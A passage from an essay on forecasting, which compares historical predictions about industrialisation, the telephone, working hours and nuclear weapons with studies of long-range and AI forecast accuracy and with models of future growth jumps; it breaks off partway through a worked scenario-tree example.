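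### What would count as evidence

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies. The last column sets them against the evidence above.

| Test | Sign of gradual change | Sign of a break | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Simple trends keep predicting performance | They fail abruptly in many fields | Epoch's index has risen steadily since 2024 |
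| Self-improvement | People still oversee the improvements | AI materially improves itself without oversight | The loop is strengthening, but probably does not yet sustain itself |
| Governance | Audits and incident reports reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight | No agreed measure |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit progress | These limits disappear | Progress has depended on ever more computing power |
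| Society | Law, schools and labour markets adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months | Most executives report no effect yet |

Most of the evidence supports gradual change for now, but some of the tests are too vague to settle an argument. People could disagree for years about whether AI had "materially" improved itself, but they could at least check a figure of 15 per cent for each index point by measurement.

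Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the first two tests concern capabilities, which they and their critics don't disagree about. A more direct test of their view is the delay between a new ability and its widespread use. If the delay stays at several years as models improve, they are probably right. If it shrinks with each generation of models, perhaps because AI agents start installing and adapting AI, their speed limits are weaker than they thought. They plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think a large effect requires such capability, but that capability alone may not be enough.

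Thresholds make some of these signs unreliable. In the wage example, employment stays the same until the machine costs less than the best-paid worker. A forecaster who watched only employment would see no sign of a break until it had begun, but could have estimated the date years ahead by comparing the machine's cost with the wage.

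## What people foresaw during earlier technological revolutions

People who lived through earlier technological revolutions also made forecasts about what would follow, and we can now check many of them. They predicted what machines would be able to do, how much people would produce, what rival governments would feel forced to do, and how ordinary people would live. Some of these kinds of forecast seem to fail more often than others.

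### The expected end of growth

The leading economists of the early Industrial Revolution, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, expected growth to end. In a passage reproduced by Liberty Fund, Ricardo called the end point a "stationary state", in which a country's wealth and resources "will not admit of increase".

The classical economists reasoned that production needs labour, capital and land, and that only the supply of land is fixed. More people need more food, more woollen cloth needs more pasture, and more iron needs more wood to fuel the furnaces. Farmers then have to use worse land or work the old land harder, so each extra worker adds less output. Wages and profits fall until growth stops. Wrigley (2003) explains in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that Adam Smith thought Holland had nearly reached this point. The Dutch government could borrow at 2 per cent while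 the English government paid 3, which Smith took as a sign that the Dutch were running out of profitable investments. The Dutch economy did stall, and the share of its people living in towns fell from 34 per cent in 1700 to about 30 per cent in 1800.

England escaped the same fate by burning coal. Plants capture only a few thousandths of the sunlight that reaches them. Wrigley cites an estimate that all the plants in the United Kingdom could supply at most as much energy each year as 40 million tons of coal, before subtracting what other animals eat. British mines produced 287 million tons in 1913. Burning a ton of coal saved about a hectare of woodland, so the 20 million tons mined each year in the early nineteenth century replaced a forest nearly as large as Great Britain.

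The economists were probably right that growth would stop if the land had to supply nearly all energy and materials. They were wrong to assume that this condition would continue to hold. Popper's argument about undiscovered knowledge does not explain the mistake, because the economists already knew about coal and steam engines but missed their importance. Londoners had burned coal for centuries, and Smith himself described an early steam engine.

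They could hardly have learned otherwise from statistics. On the estimates Wrigley uses, British output per head grew by only about 0.35 per cent a year between 1760 and 1831. A new industry can also take a long time to change the total. In Wrigley's example, a modern sector that starts as a tenth of the economy and grows at 4 per cent a year takes 74 years to match the size of the rest, which grows at 1 per cent. The clearest sign of change was that output per head did not fall even when the English population was growing by about 1.7 per cent a year, fast enough to double in just over forty years. Past experience suggested that it should have fallen.

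The economists may not have held their view as firmly as later summaries suggest. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, writes that all three dismissed the possibility of what people now call an industrial revolution. But in *Funding System*, an encyclopaedia article of 1820, Ricardo wrote that even the richest country in Europe was "yet far distant" from the limit to growth, and that a country that could import its food could keep growing indefinitely. Victorian Britain did import much of its food, so his forecast was good for Britain, though it would not have worked for the world as a whole, which cannot import food.

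In an 1830 essay that Econlib reproduces, the historian Thomas Macaulay imagined telling his readers that by 1930 the British Isles would hold fifty million people, better fed, dressed and housed than the English of his time. The actual population was about 49 million. He also imagined that every house would have machines built "on principles yet undiscovered". Michael Faraday discovered the principle of the electric generator in 1831, and by 1930 many homes had electric lights and radios. Macaulay could say that such machines would exist without knowing what they would be. But he also imagined "no travelling but by steam", which ruled out the car and the aeroplane.

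Macaulay had no theory of why growth would continue. He argued mainly that people had always been wrong to think improvement was about to stop. Ricardo had a better theory but made a worse forecast. Extrapolation is still not a safe method, because von Foerster and his colleagues made a similar argument about population in 1960, shortly before population growth began to slow.

### What the telephone would do

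In *Forecasting the Telephone*, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool (1982) compared early predictions of the telephone's effects on society with what happened. He covered the period from 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, to the Second World War, and looked for what the successful forecasters had in common.

A list of early predictions about the telephone from Elon University includes world peace, less loneliness, a decline in the art of writing, and help for both police and criminals. Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but the people who built the telephone system and experts on policing did not.

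Pool found that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with attention to who would pay for the service. In March 1878, the first commercial telephone exchange was two months old, and most customers rented telephones in pairs to connect two fixed places. That month, Bell wrote to investors describing a network that would link homes, shops and factories through a central office. He predicted that it would let any two people in a city talk, and eventually people in distant cities too.

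Bell's successful forecast is less impressive than it looks, because he was writing to people who could pay to build what he described. His letter was partly a plan, so it helped to make the forecast come true. Journalists who predicted that the telephone would defeat crime could not help bring that about in the same way.

Someone who understood a new technology perfectly might still have been unable to tell which of its social effects would be larger. The telephone, for example, often supported opposing trends. It let managers work at the top of a skyscraper without employing a crowd of messengers, but it also let them move to a suburb and stay in touch with the office.

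Pool made forecasts of his own in 1968, for a book about the year 2018. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore on how the book's predictions turned out. Pool correctly expected storing information in a computer to become cheaper than storing it on paper. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly expected people to send pictures and text, and to operate distant computers, almost as widely as they made telephone calls. Pierce added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess." Lepore found that most of the machines in the book had consequences "wildly different" from those its contributors expected.

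A broader study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were again significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts did little or no better than anyone else, which seems to conflict with Pool's result. Bell and his colleagues may have done well because they had to find customers, or because they could carry out their own plans, rather than because they were experts.

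### Keynes on income and leisure

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He also suggested that people might work fifteen hours a week.

The fourfold to eightfold rise that Keynes forecast over a century requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. British output per head had grown by about 1 per cent a year over the previous century, enough for only about a threefold rise. Keynes therefore expected growth to speed up, and he published the forecast during the Great Depression. With four years of the forecast left, output per head in Britain and the United States is roughly four to six times its 1930 level.

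Keynes also expected people to be close to solving "the economic problem", by which he meant scarcity, if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. A world war began nine years later, and world population has since quadrupled. His forecast of living standards held despite both, partly because steady growth over a century can make up for large shocks. If a recession cuts output by 10 per cent and growth then resumes at 2 per cent a year, the economy ends up only about five years behind.

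The fifteen-hour week did not arrive. Full-time employees in Britain and the United States still usually work more than 35 hours. Taken literally, the forecasts of a fifteen-hour week and a standard of living four to eight times as high were also hard to satisfy together. If people worked 48 hours a week in 1930, they would have to produce 3.2 times as much per hour to earn the same amount in 15 hours. To live four times as well, they would have to produce about 13 times as much per hour, and to live eight times as well, about 26 times as much. Output per hour has risen by much less than either of those amounts.

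People could still have chosen shorter hours and a smaller rise in income. If output per hour rose sixfold, someone working 15 hours a week would earn nearly twice as much as a person working 48 hours a week in 1930. Keynes thought people would eventually feel they had enough. In *Revisiting Keynes*, Pecchi and Piga note that he imagined people who had no desire to consume for its own sake. He recognised that some people want things to feel superior to others, and that this desire may have no limit, but he seems to have underestimated how much it would affect working hours.

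Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* gives a different explanation, that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off have received most of the productivity gains since then. This probably explains part of the failure, since people whose pay barely rises cannot easily afford to work less. It cannot explain all of it, because many well-paid lawyers and managers also work long hours, and ordinary incomes are still far higher than in 1930.

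Keynes was also closer to right about leisure than about the working week. People now spend longer in education and often live for decades after they retire, so work takes up a smaller part of their lives than one would guess from weekly hours alone. He correctly expected people to use some of their extra wealth to work less, but he did not foresee how they would do it.

### The bomb and the arms race

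In July 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr sent President Roosevelt a memorandum about the atomic bomb that American and British scientists were building. He warned that without an agreement to control it, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union before they used the bomb, while there was still a chance of building trust. He repeated the warning in a second memorandum in March 1945.

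In June 1945, scientists in Chicago who worked on the bomb forecast how long the American monopoly would last. The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report after the committee's chairman, James Franck, said that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself "for more than a few years", because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. It warned that an arms race was "certain to ensue" without effective international control, and estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima.

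Not everyone with access to the facts saw this. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. The scientists had some luck with the date, since Soviet spies had obtained the design of an American bomb, which probably saved their country a year or two. But the scientists' main reasoning was sound. Anyone could use the same physics, and a government that feared its rival would want the bomb whether or not the rival had one. The committee had found two invariants, in the sense used earlier, because neither fact depended on how the new technology would develop.

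The committee reasoned well but had little influence. The historian Wellerstein (2012) notes that it also argued for demonstrating the bomb before any use on an inhabited city, and the government did not follow this advice. Governments never established the international control that Bohr and the committee wanted, so later events do not show whether it would have prevented the arms race. Sixty years later, Vaynman (2005) wrote that the same questions about controlling nuclear material and restraining an arms race were still unresolved.

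The same reasoning about incentives can also predict developments that never happen. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Reasoning from incentives correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would build a bomb, but not that countries such as Sweden would choose not to. Many governments that could have built one relied on an ally's protection instead, or decided that it would be too expensive and lose them too much goodwill.

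Other expectations about the atomic age failed more clearly. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". But fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. If fuel is a fifth of the cost, free uranium would make the electricity only a fifth cheaper, because the cost of the power station would remain.

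In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways: human extinction, a collapse into barbarism, or a single world government. He left out what happened, a long and dangerous peace between armed rivals. Ten years later, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within a decade, by accident or through folly. The peace shows that Snow should not have been certain, but it does not show that the danger was small. Even if the chance of nuclear war before 2000 was one in three, war was still less likely than peace.

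### Which kinds of claim held up

| Type of claim | Forecasts that held up | Forecasts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| What technology can do | A telephone network linking any two people; household machines based on undiscovered principles | All travel by steam |
| How much | Living standards four to eight times higher; fifty million people in the British Isles | An end to growth; electricity too cheap to meter |
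| What rivals will do | A nuclear arms race; the loss of the American monopoly within a few years | Fifteen or more nuclear powers by the 1970s |
| How people will live | More leisure over a lifetime | A fifteen-hour week; an end to crime; world peace |

Forecasts of how people would live were the least accurate. They involve all the uncertainties of the other forecasts, and they also depend on what people will choose to do with their new abilities. People can use the same ability in opposite ways, and they can change their minds about what they want. Forecasts of what technology could do went wrong mainly when they ruled out alternatives. Macaulay's prediction about household machines would come true as long as people kept inventing, but his prediction about steam would fail if anyone invented a better engine.

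Forecasts of quantities have a more mixed record. Keynes and Ricardo both predicted the long-run course of production. Keynes assumed that invention and investment would continue, which they did, while Ricardo relied on a constraint that was already weakening. A forecaster in 1820 would have had to ask what a forecast assumed and whether anything already known could make that assumption false, because the type of claim alone did not show whether to trust it.

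The successful forecasts were also often easier to meet. Keynes gave a range whose top was twice its bottom, and the Franck Report predicted an arms race only under a certain condition. The failed forecast of a fifteen-hour week was a single number. Part of the apparent difference between types of claim may therefore come from how precisely people made them.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a fair sample, because people remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) tells how William Orton, the president of Western Union, became famous for refusing to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876. Hardly anyone remembers the businessmen who turned down patents that proved worthless. Likewise, if a thousand people each make a forecast with a one in a hundred chance of success, about ten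 will be right, and later writers may quote only those ten. Wise's study is better evidence on this point because it was not limited to famous predictions.

Vague wording makes the scoring uncertain too. Macaulay hedged by writing "We prophesy nothing", and Russell made an exception for the unforeseeable. The Franck Report did not say how many bombs would count as an arms race. A stricter judge could move several entries in the table from one column to the other.

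All these forecasts were also about human beings, both before and after the change. The Chicago scientists could predict the Soviet response partly by asking what they would want their own government to do in the same position. A forecaster could not rely on this method if a capability jump put nonhuman minds in charge. Keynes misjudged how people would spend their time, even though they were much like him.

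## How accurate long-range and AI forecasts have been

Studies that collect a whole set of forecasts and check them all provide better evidence than famous forecasts do. Few such studies cover forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) describes searching for them on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and finding little he could learn from.

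Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is much clearer, and it was about 4 per cent too high. But forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so it is hard to tell whether a miss of that size should count as a failure. Muehlhauser also found that there was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, which matters because a forecaster could be right every time by predicting only what everybody already expected.

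Researchers can do better when forecasters state probabilities. They usually grade these with the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance to an event that happens scores

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01,

and would have scored 0.81 if it had not happened. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. Exaggeration does not pay under this rule. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if he says so, but 0.30 if he claims to be certain.

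### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock once wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". He had collected long-range forecasts himself in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

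Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. About a third of the participants in each year specialised in nuclear weapons. The 1997 participants also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes, a subject in which nine of them specialised.

The table gives average Brier scores. The rows marked "frequency only" show the scores of a hypothetical forecaster who knew how often such changes would happen but not where, and so gave every case the same probability. Nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that frequency, so these rows are a fairly demanding comparison.

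| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, frequency only | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, frequency only | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists outperformed the other participants in 25-year forecasts. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to countries that became nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that did not, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for the others. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others, so they were not just raising more alarms. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up on the same data, found that the specialists'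 advantage grew as the horizon lengthened.

Specialists in borders had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that break up a country. One participant reasoned in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but had strong reasons not to, and that these were weakest in South Asia and North Korea.

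Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they accept that sceptics can attribute the result to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". All the nuclear successes come from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and India and Pakistan tested their weapons in the same year. The study therefore shows that people can sometimes forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it is weak evidence about how often they can.

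The participants in 1997 also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Nuclear specialists put it at 11 per cent and the others at 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over their 10-year and 25-year forecasts against 0.73 for everyone else (lower is better). People who give little weight to upheavals score well in a calm period, whether or not they were right to do so, so it is risky to choose forecasters of a capability jump by their past scores alone.

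### Writers and futurists

Arb Research, a consultancy, scored much more casual forecasts over longer periods. It collected about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and picked out the predictions. These writers were famous for their stories, so nobody had selected them for being right about the future. About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions for at least 30 years ahead came true, as did about 35 per cent of Heinlein's.

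In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Getting half of such predictions right may be less impressive than it seems, because some were easy, such as Heinlein's correct prediction that there would be no time travel. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty to account for this, though such ratings are partly a matter of taste.

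The scoring depended on judgement too. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb took this to mean space travel for large numbers of people and marked it wrong. One reader objected that the first satellite flew only eight years later, but then looked up the original passage and found the prediction in a discussion of hospitals on the Moon, which fits Arb's reading.

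In 1999, Kurzweil made predictions about 2009 and 2019. Roughly as many of his predictions for 2009 were right as wrong, but for 2019 the wrong ones outnumbered the right ones by almost three to one. The extra ten years probably made prediction harder, but his predictions for 2019 may also have been bolder.

The accuracy of a forecast depends on its subject as well as its horizon. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined forecasts from 1967. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this to steady trends in computing's cost and capability, which were already visible in 1967 and continued afterwards. People can therefore forecast a technology decades ahead if its existing trends continue.

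### Forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI have had only a few years to build a record. The largest test is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, ran between June and October 2022. The institute analyses the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of an American intelligence agency's tournament, or did very well on a public forecasting site. By mid-2025, 38 of the institute's questions had answers, and the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

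*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI, however. Language models did much better than forecast on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, they had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while the experts had given 24.6 per cent.

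A yes-or-no forecast of 9.7 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.82 if the event happens, and a forecast of 24.6 per cent gets 0.57. Answering 50 per cent would have scored far better in both cases. But the tests all measured language models, so these bad scores may reflect a single mistake about how fast such models would improve.

The superforecasters' usual habits may have contributed to their mistake. Starting from how often something has happened before and expecting little change works well on most questions about world affairs, but it makes forecasts about a fast-moving technology too cautious. The Institute has since found signs of the same error among experts, reporting in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress.

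Other forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes people by the end of 2027. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. In a July 2026 update, they changed this to "more like 75%".

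If that shortfall stayed constant, events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029 at the first pace and at the end of 2028 at the second. But in the scenario, progress accelerates as AI takes over AI research. If that feedback is weak, the delay could be much longer, and good marks for 2025 would have given little warning of it. The forecasters also graded themselves, and a percentage of the forecast pace, unlike a Brier score, cannot show whether they were overconfident.

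### When experts expect human-level machines

Current forecasts of AGI differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2047. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AGI within years rather than decades.

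The panel's dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI had arrived. Someone who held that view and also accepted the median date of 2050 would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and would think AGI more likely than not only by some later date.

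Such dates can also move quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, compares two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The second milestone should follow soon after the first if machines are cheap enough, but researchers in the later survey placed them 69 years apart.

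Forecasters who keep moving their predicted dates in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly, because anyone who expects to predict an earlier date next year should predict it now. A single large revision may be a reasonable response to surprising news. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates in recent years. They also point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

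Unclear questions make this harder. In one round, the Institute asked its panel what percentage of members would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030, then reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. A critic noted that a panel member should answer 30 per cent for the slow scenario whether they are certain that 30 per cent will choose it or think this only slightly more likely than not.

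All these dates concern the arrival of a technology rather than its social effects, which were harder to forecast in the historical cases.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become much better at forecasting. In a 2023 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, GPT-4's forecasts were significantly less accurate than the median of the human participants, and not significantly better than answering 50 per cent to every question. In 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest in forecasting current events, against human competitors. Luck may have helped it win, but the improvement over three years is too large to be explained by luck alone.

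People disagree about how soon AI will overtake the best human forecasters in general. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat their scores on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. Good Judgment, a company whose business is human superforecasters, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more confident in AI than they were. The company argues that people and AI together will do best. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion but may still be right.

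Tetlock's results allow a rough estimate of how much further ahead better forecasters could predict. Average error grew by about 0.005 for each additional year ahead on the border questions, and by about 0.002 on the nuclear questions. If an AI system cut the error by 0.02 at every horizon, which is roughly the advantage nuclear specialists had over other participants, it could forecast borders 14 years ahead as accurately as people forecast them 10 years ahead. For nuclear weapons, its 20-year forecasts would be as accurate as people's 10-year forecasts. The gain would be much smaller in a chaotic system such as the pinball table.

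AI forecasters might help more with the limit Vinge described. If they improve along with the other machines, they may stay close in ability to the minds they are predicting, even as people fall behind. But people would then have to decide whether to trust forecasts they could not work out for themselves. They could check the system's record, but a 25-year forecast takes 25 years to score, however capable the forecaster is. A record on questions about the next few months would be weak evidence that the system could predict life after a capability jump. Like people, the system would have learned from the world before the jump, and its forecasts could change events once enough people trusted them.

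### Scores from one side of a jump

Nobody has yet taken forecasts made before a capability jump comparable to industrialisation and scored them against what happened afterwards. Tetlock's participants lived through the collapse of the Soviet Union and the spread of the internet, but countries, borders and bombs meant much the same in 2022 as in 1988. The American predictions that Wise checked come closer to such a test because people made them while electricity and cars were spreading, but sustained growth and constant invention were already normal by then.

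METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict the effects on society if AI progress accelerated in various hypothetical ways. These forecasts are conditional, so nobody can score them unless something like the assumed acceleration happens. The Institute's larger panel has also made unconditional forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the panel's experts expect AI to assist in 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, and to provide daily companionship for about 15 per cent of adults. Checking these forecasts in 2030 will at least show how well experts can predict the early social effects of AI.

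Until then, the best clue is how forecast error grows with the time horizon. Error grows partly because knowledge becomes less useful and partly because more borders change in 25 years than in five, which gives forecasters more chances to be wrong. The "frequency only" rows in the table help to separate these two causes. Compared with someone who knew only the overall frequency, participants had about a third less error on borders at five years but only about an eighth less at 25. Nuclear specialists' error was about two thirds lower at 10 years and still about half lower at 25. Useful knowledge therefore fades with time, but much more slowly in some subjects than in others. It seems reasonable to expect such differences after a jump too, with forecasts based on physics and engineering lasting longest.

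Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to forecasters' scores and extended them. On these projections, border forecasts become no better than always answering "50 per cent" shortly after the 50-year mark, while nuclear specialists still beat that standard after 100 years. The curves assume that the world keeps changing at about the same rate and in the same ways. A capability jump would put that assumption in doubt, so the curves may not show how large forecasting errors would be after one.

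The number of years ahead might not be the right measure of a forecast's difficulty. If a jump packed 25 years' worth of border changes into five, a five-year forecast could be as hard as a 25-year one is now, and its typical error would rise from 0.06 to 0.15. This assumes the changes would be of a familiar kind. A jump might also create new kinds of state that nobody had thought to ask about, or make borders very easy to predict if one government controlled all of them and wanted to keep them in place.

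## How to forecast when no past case fits

Hanson measured history in doublings of the world economy rather than in years, which let him compare the spread of farming with the industrial revolution thousands of years later. He used these jumps as a *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. Forecasters usually start by choosing a reference class. For example, an insurer estimates the chance that a house will burn down by counting how many similar houses burned down last year. But there have been very few capability jumps, and forecasters disagree about how to count them.

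### Estimating the next jump from earlier ones

Hanson (1998) described two million years of world output in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* as a series of periods, each with its own growth rate. In his May 2000 revision, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, and every 909 years once farming dominated. He put the doubling time of a fully industrial economy at 6.3 years, though output was actually doubling about every 15 years because, in his model, the change to industry was still under way. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry about 140-fold. After another jump of either size, the economy would double roughly every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

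Hanson also fitted a simpler model, in which old and new economies grow side by side without affecting each other. It fitted the same history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent for the model he preferred. But it needed an extra period between farming and industry, which added two smaller speed-ups to the list of past cases. This model puts the next doubling time between about two and a half weeks and four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19 per cent a year, less than the 30 per cent that economists often call explosive. One that doubles every two weeks grows about 67-million-fold in a year. Models that fit the history about equally well can therefore give very different forecasts of growth after a jump.

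To test the models, Hanson refitted them using only data up to 1900 and compared their predictions with the twentieth century. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the change to industry 40 years later than it had when fitted to the full data. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was almost the same as before, so he concluded that such models estimate growth rates better than dates. However, industry was already spreading in 1900, so the test doesn't show whether the models could predict a change that hadn't yet begun.

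Hanson's estimate also varied between versions. In June 1998, his post *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a doubling time between one month and four years. In a December 2000 revision, he wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a much faster period might begin within a century. In 2008, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that a jump like the last two would speed up growth by 60 to 250 times, so an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. But 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. His range of a week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier model better.

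The estimated chance of another jump depends even more on how one counts. Hanson's 2008 article gives nine doublings of output for the hunting era, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. Two jumps in 26 doublings is one in 13, which at 15 years per doubling implies about a 41 per cent chance of a jump in the next century. But those 26 doublings took about two million years, and two jumps in that time imply a chance of only 0.01 per cent per century. Counting by doublings seems more sensible if larger economies produce more inventions, but two jumps are too few to test that theory of what causes them.

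Forecasters can also treat the same history as one continuous process. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single equation to world output since 10,000 BC. In this model, an economy ten times larger tends to grow about 3.5 times as fast, while random shocks push output up or down. The farming and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a long acceleration. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047, which is physically impossible. Roodman suggests that output might still rise enormously, or might collapse if growth destroys something the economy needs. He offers the projection as a challenge to forecasts of steady growth, without claiming that it should replace them.

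### Hanson and Yudkowsky on learning from so few cases

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether so few cases could guide anyone. They used *outside view* for starting from similar past cases and *inside view* for reasoning from the details of the present one. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for questions such as when a student will finish an essay, because many students have been late for similar reasons, but he thought it failed when the underlying causes changed. Farming and industry had left the human brain much as it was, he argued, whereas AI would change what does the inventing. He expected people who applied the outside view to AI to end up arguing about which past cases were similar. He preferred to reason about causes, and to draw only rough conclusions where the arguments strongly favored one answer.

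Hanson distrusted causal stories that nobody had checked against past events. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he admitted it would be foolish to confidently expect every past pattern to continue, but thought it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see".

Hanson was right that even two cases are evidence. History contains two large accelerations in growth, so another is more plausible than it would seem from the past century's steady growth alone. Hanson also doubted that a single machine would secretly improve itself and take over the world within a week, and AI has so far developed more as he expected. Sarma and colleagues note that four companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, and that each briefly claimed to lead on tests of ability.

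Yudkowsky was right that a forecaster cannot learn from past cases what will cause the next jump, or whether it will resemble the others. Hanson, for example, thought that copying a human brain was the best chance of building a human-level machine within a century, and that machines were unlikely to get there soon by absorbing written knowledge. The large language models that have since driven progress in AI are much closer to the approach he doubted. Past jumps are a good reason to take a large acceleration seriously, but they are weak evidence that it will be 60-fold rather than 5-fold, and they do not show what people's lives would be like afterwards.

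### Splitting the question

When a reference class gives little guidance, a forecaster can split a question into parts that are easier to judge. A *scenario tree* does this by branching at each uncertain event. The forecaster gives each branch a probability, and those for later branches are conditional forecasts, which assume that the earlier events on the path have happened.

For example, suppose a forecaster wants the chance that wages will fall sharply by 2050 because of AI or for any other reason. She makes four estimates:

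- 60 per cent that machines able to do most paid work will exist by 2040
- 50 per cent that companies will use them widely, if they exist
- 40 per cent that wages will fall sharply, if companies use them widely
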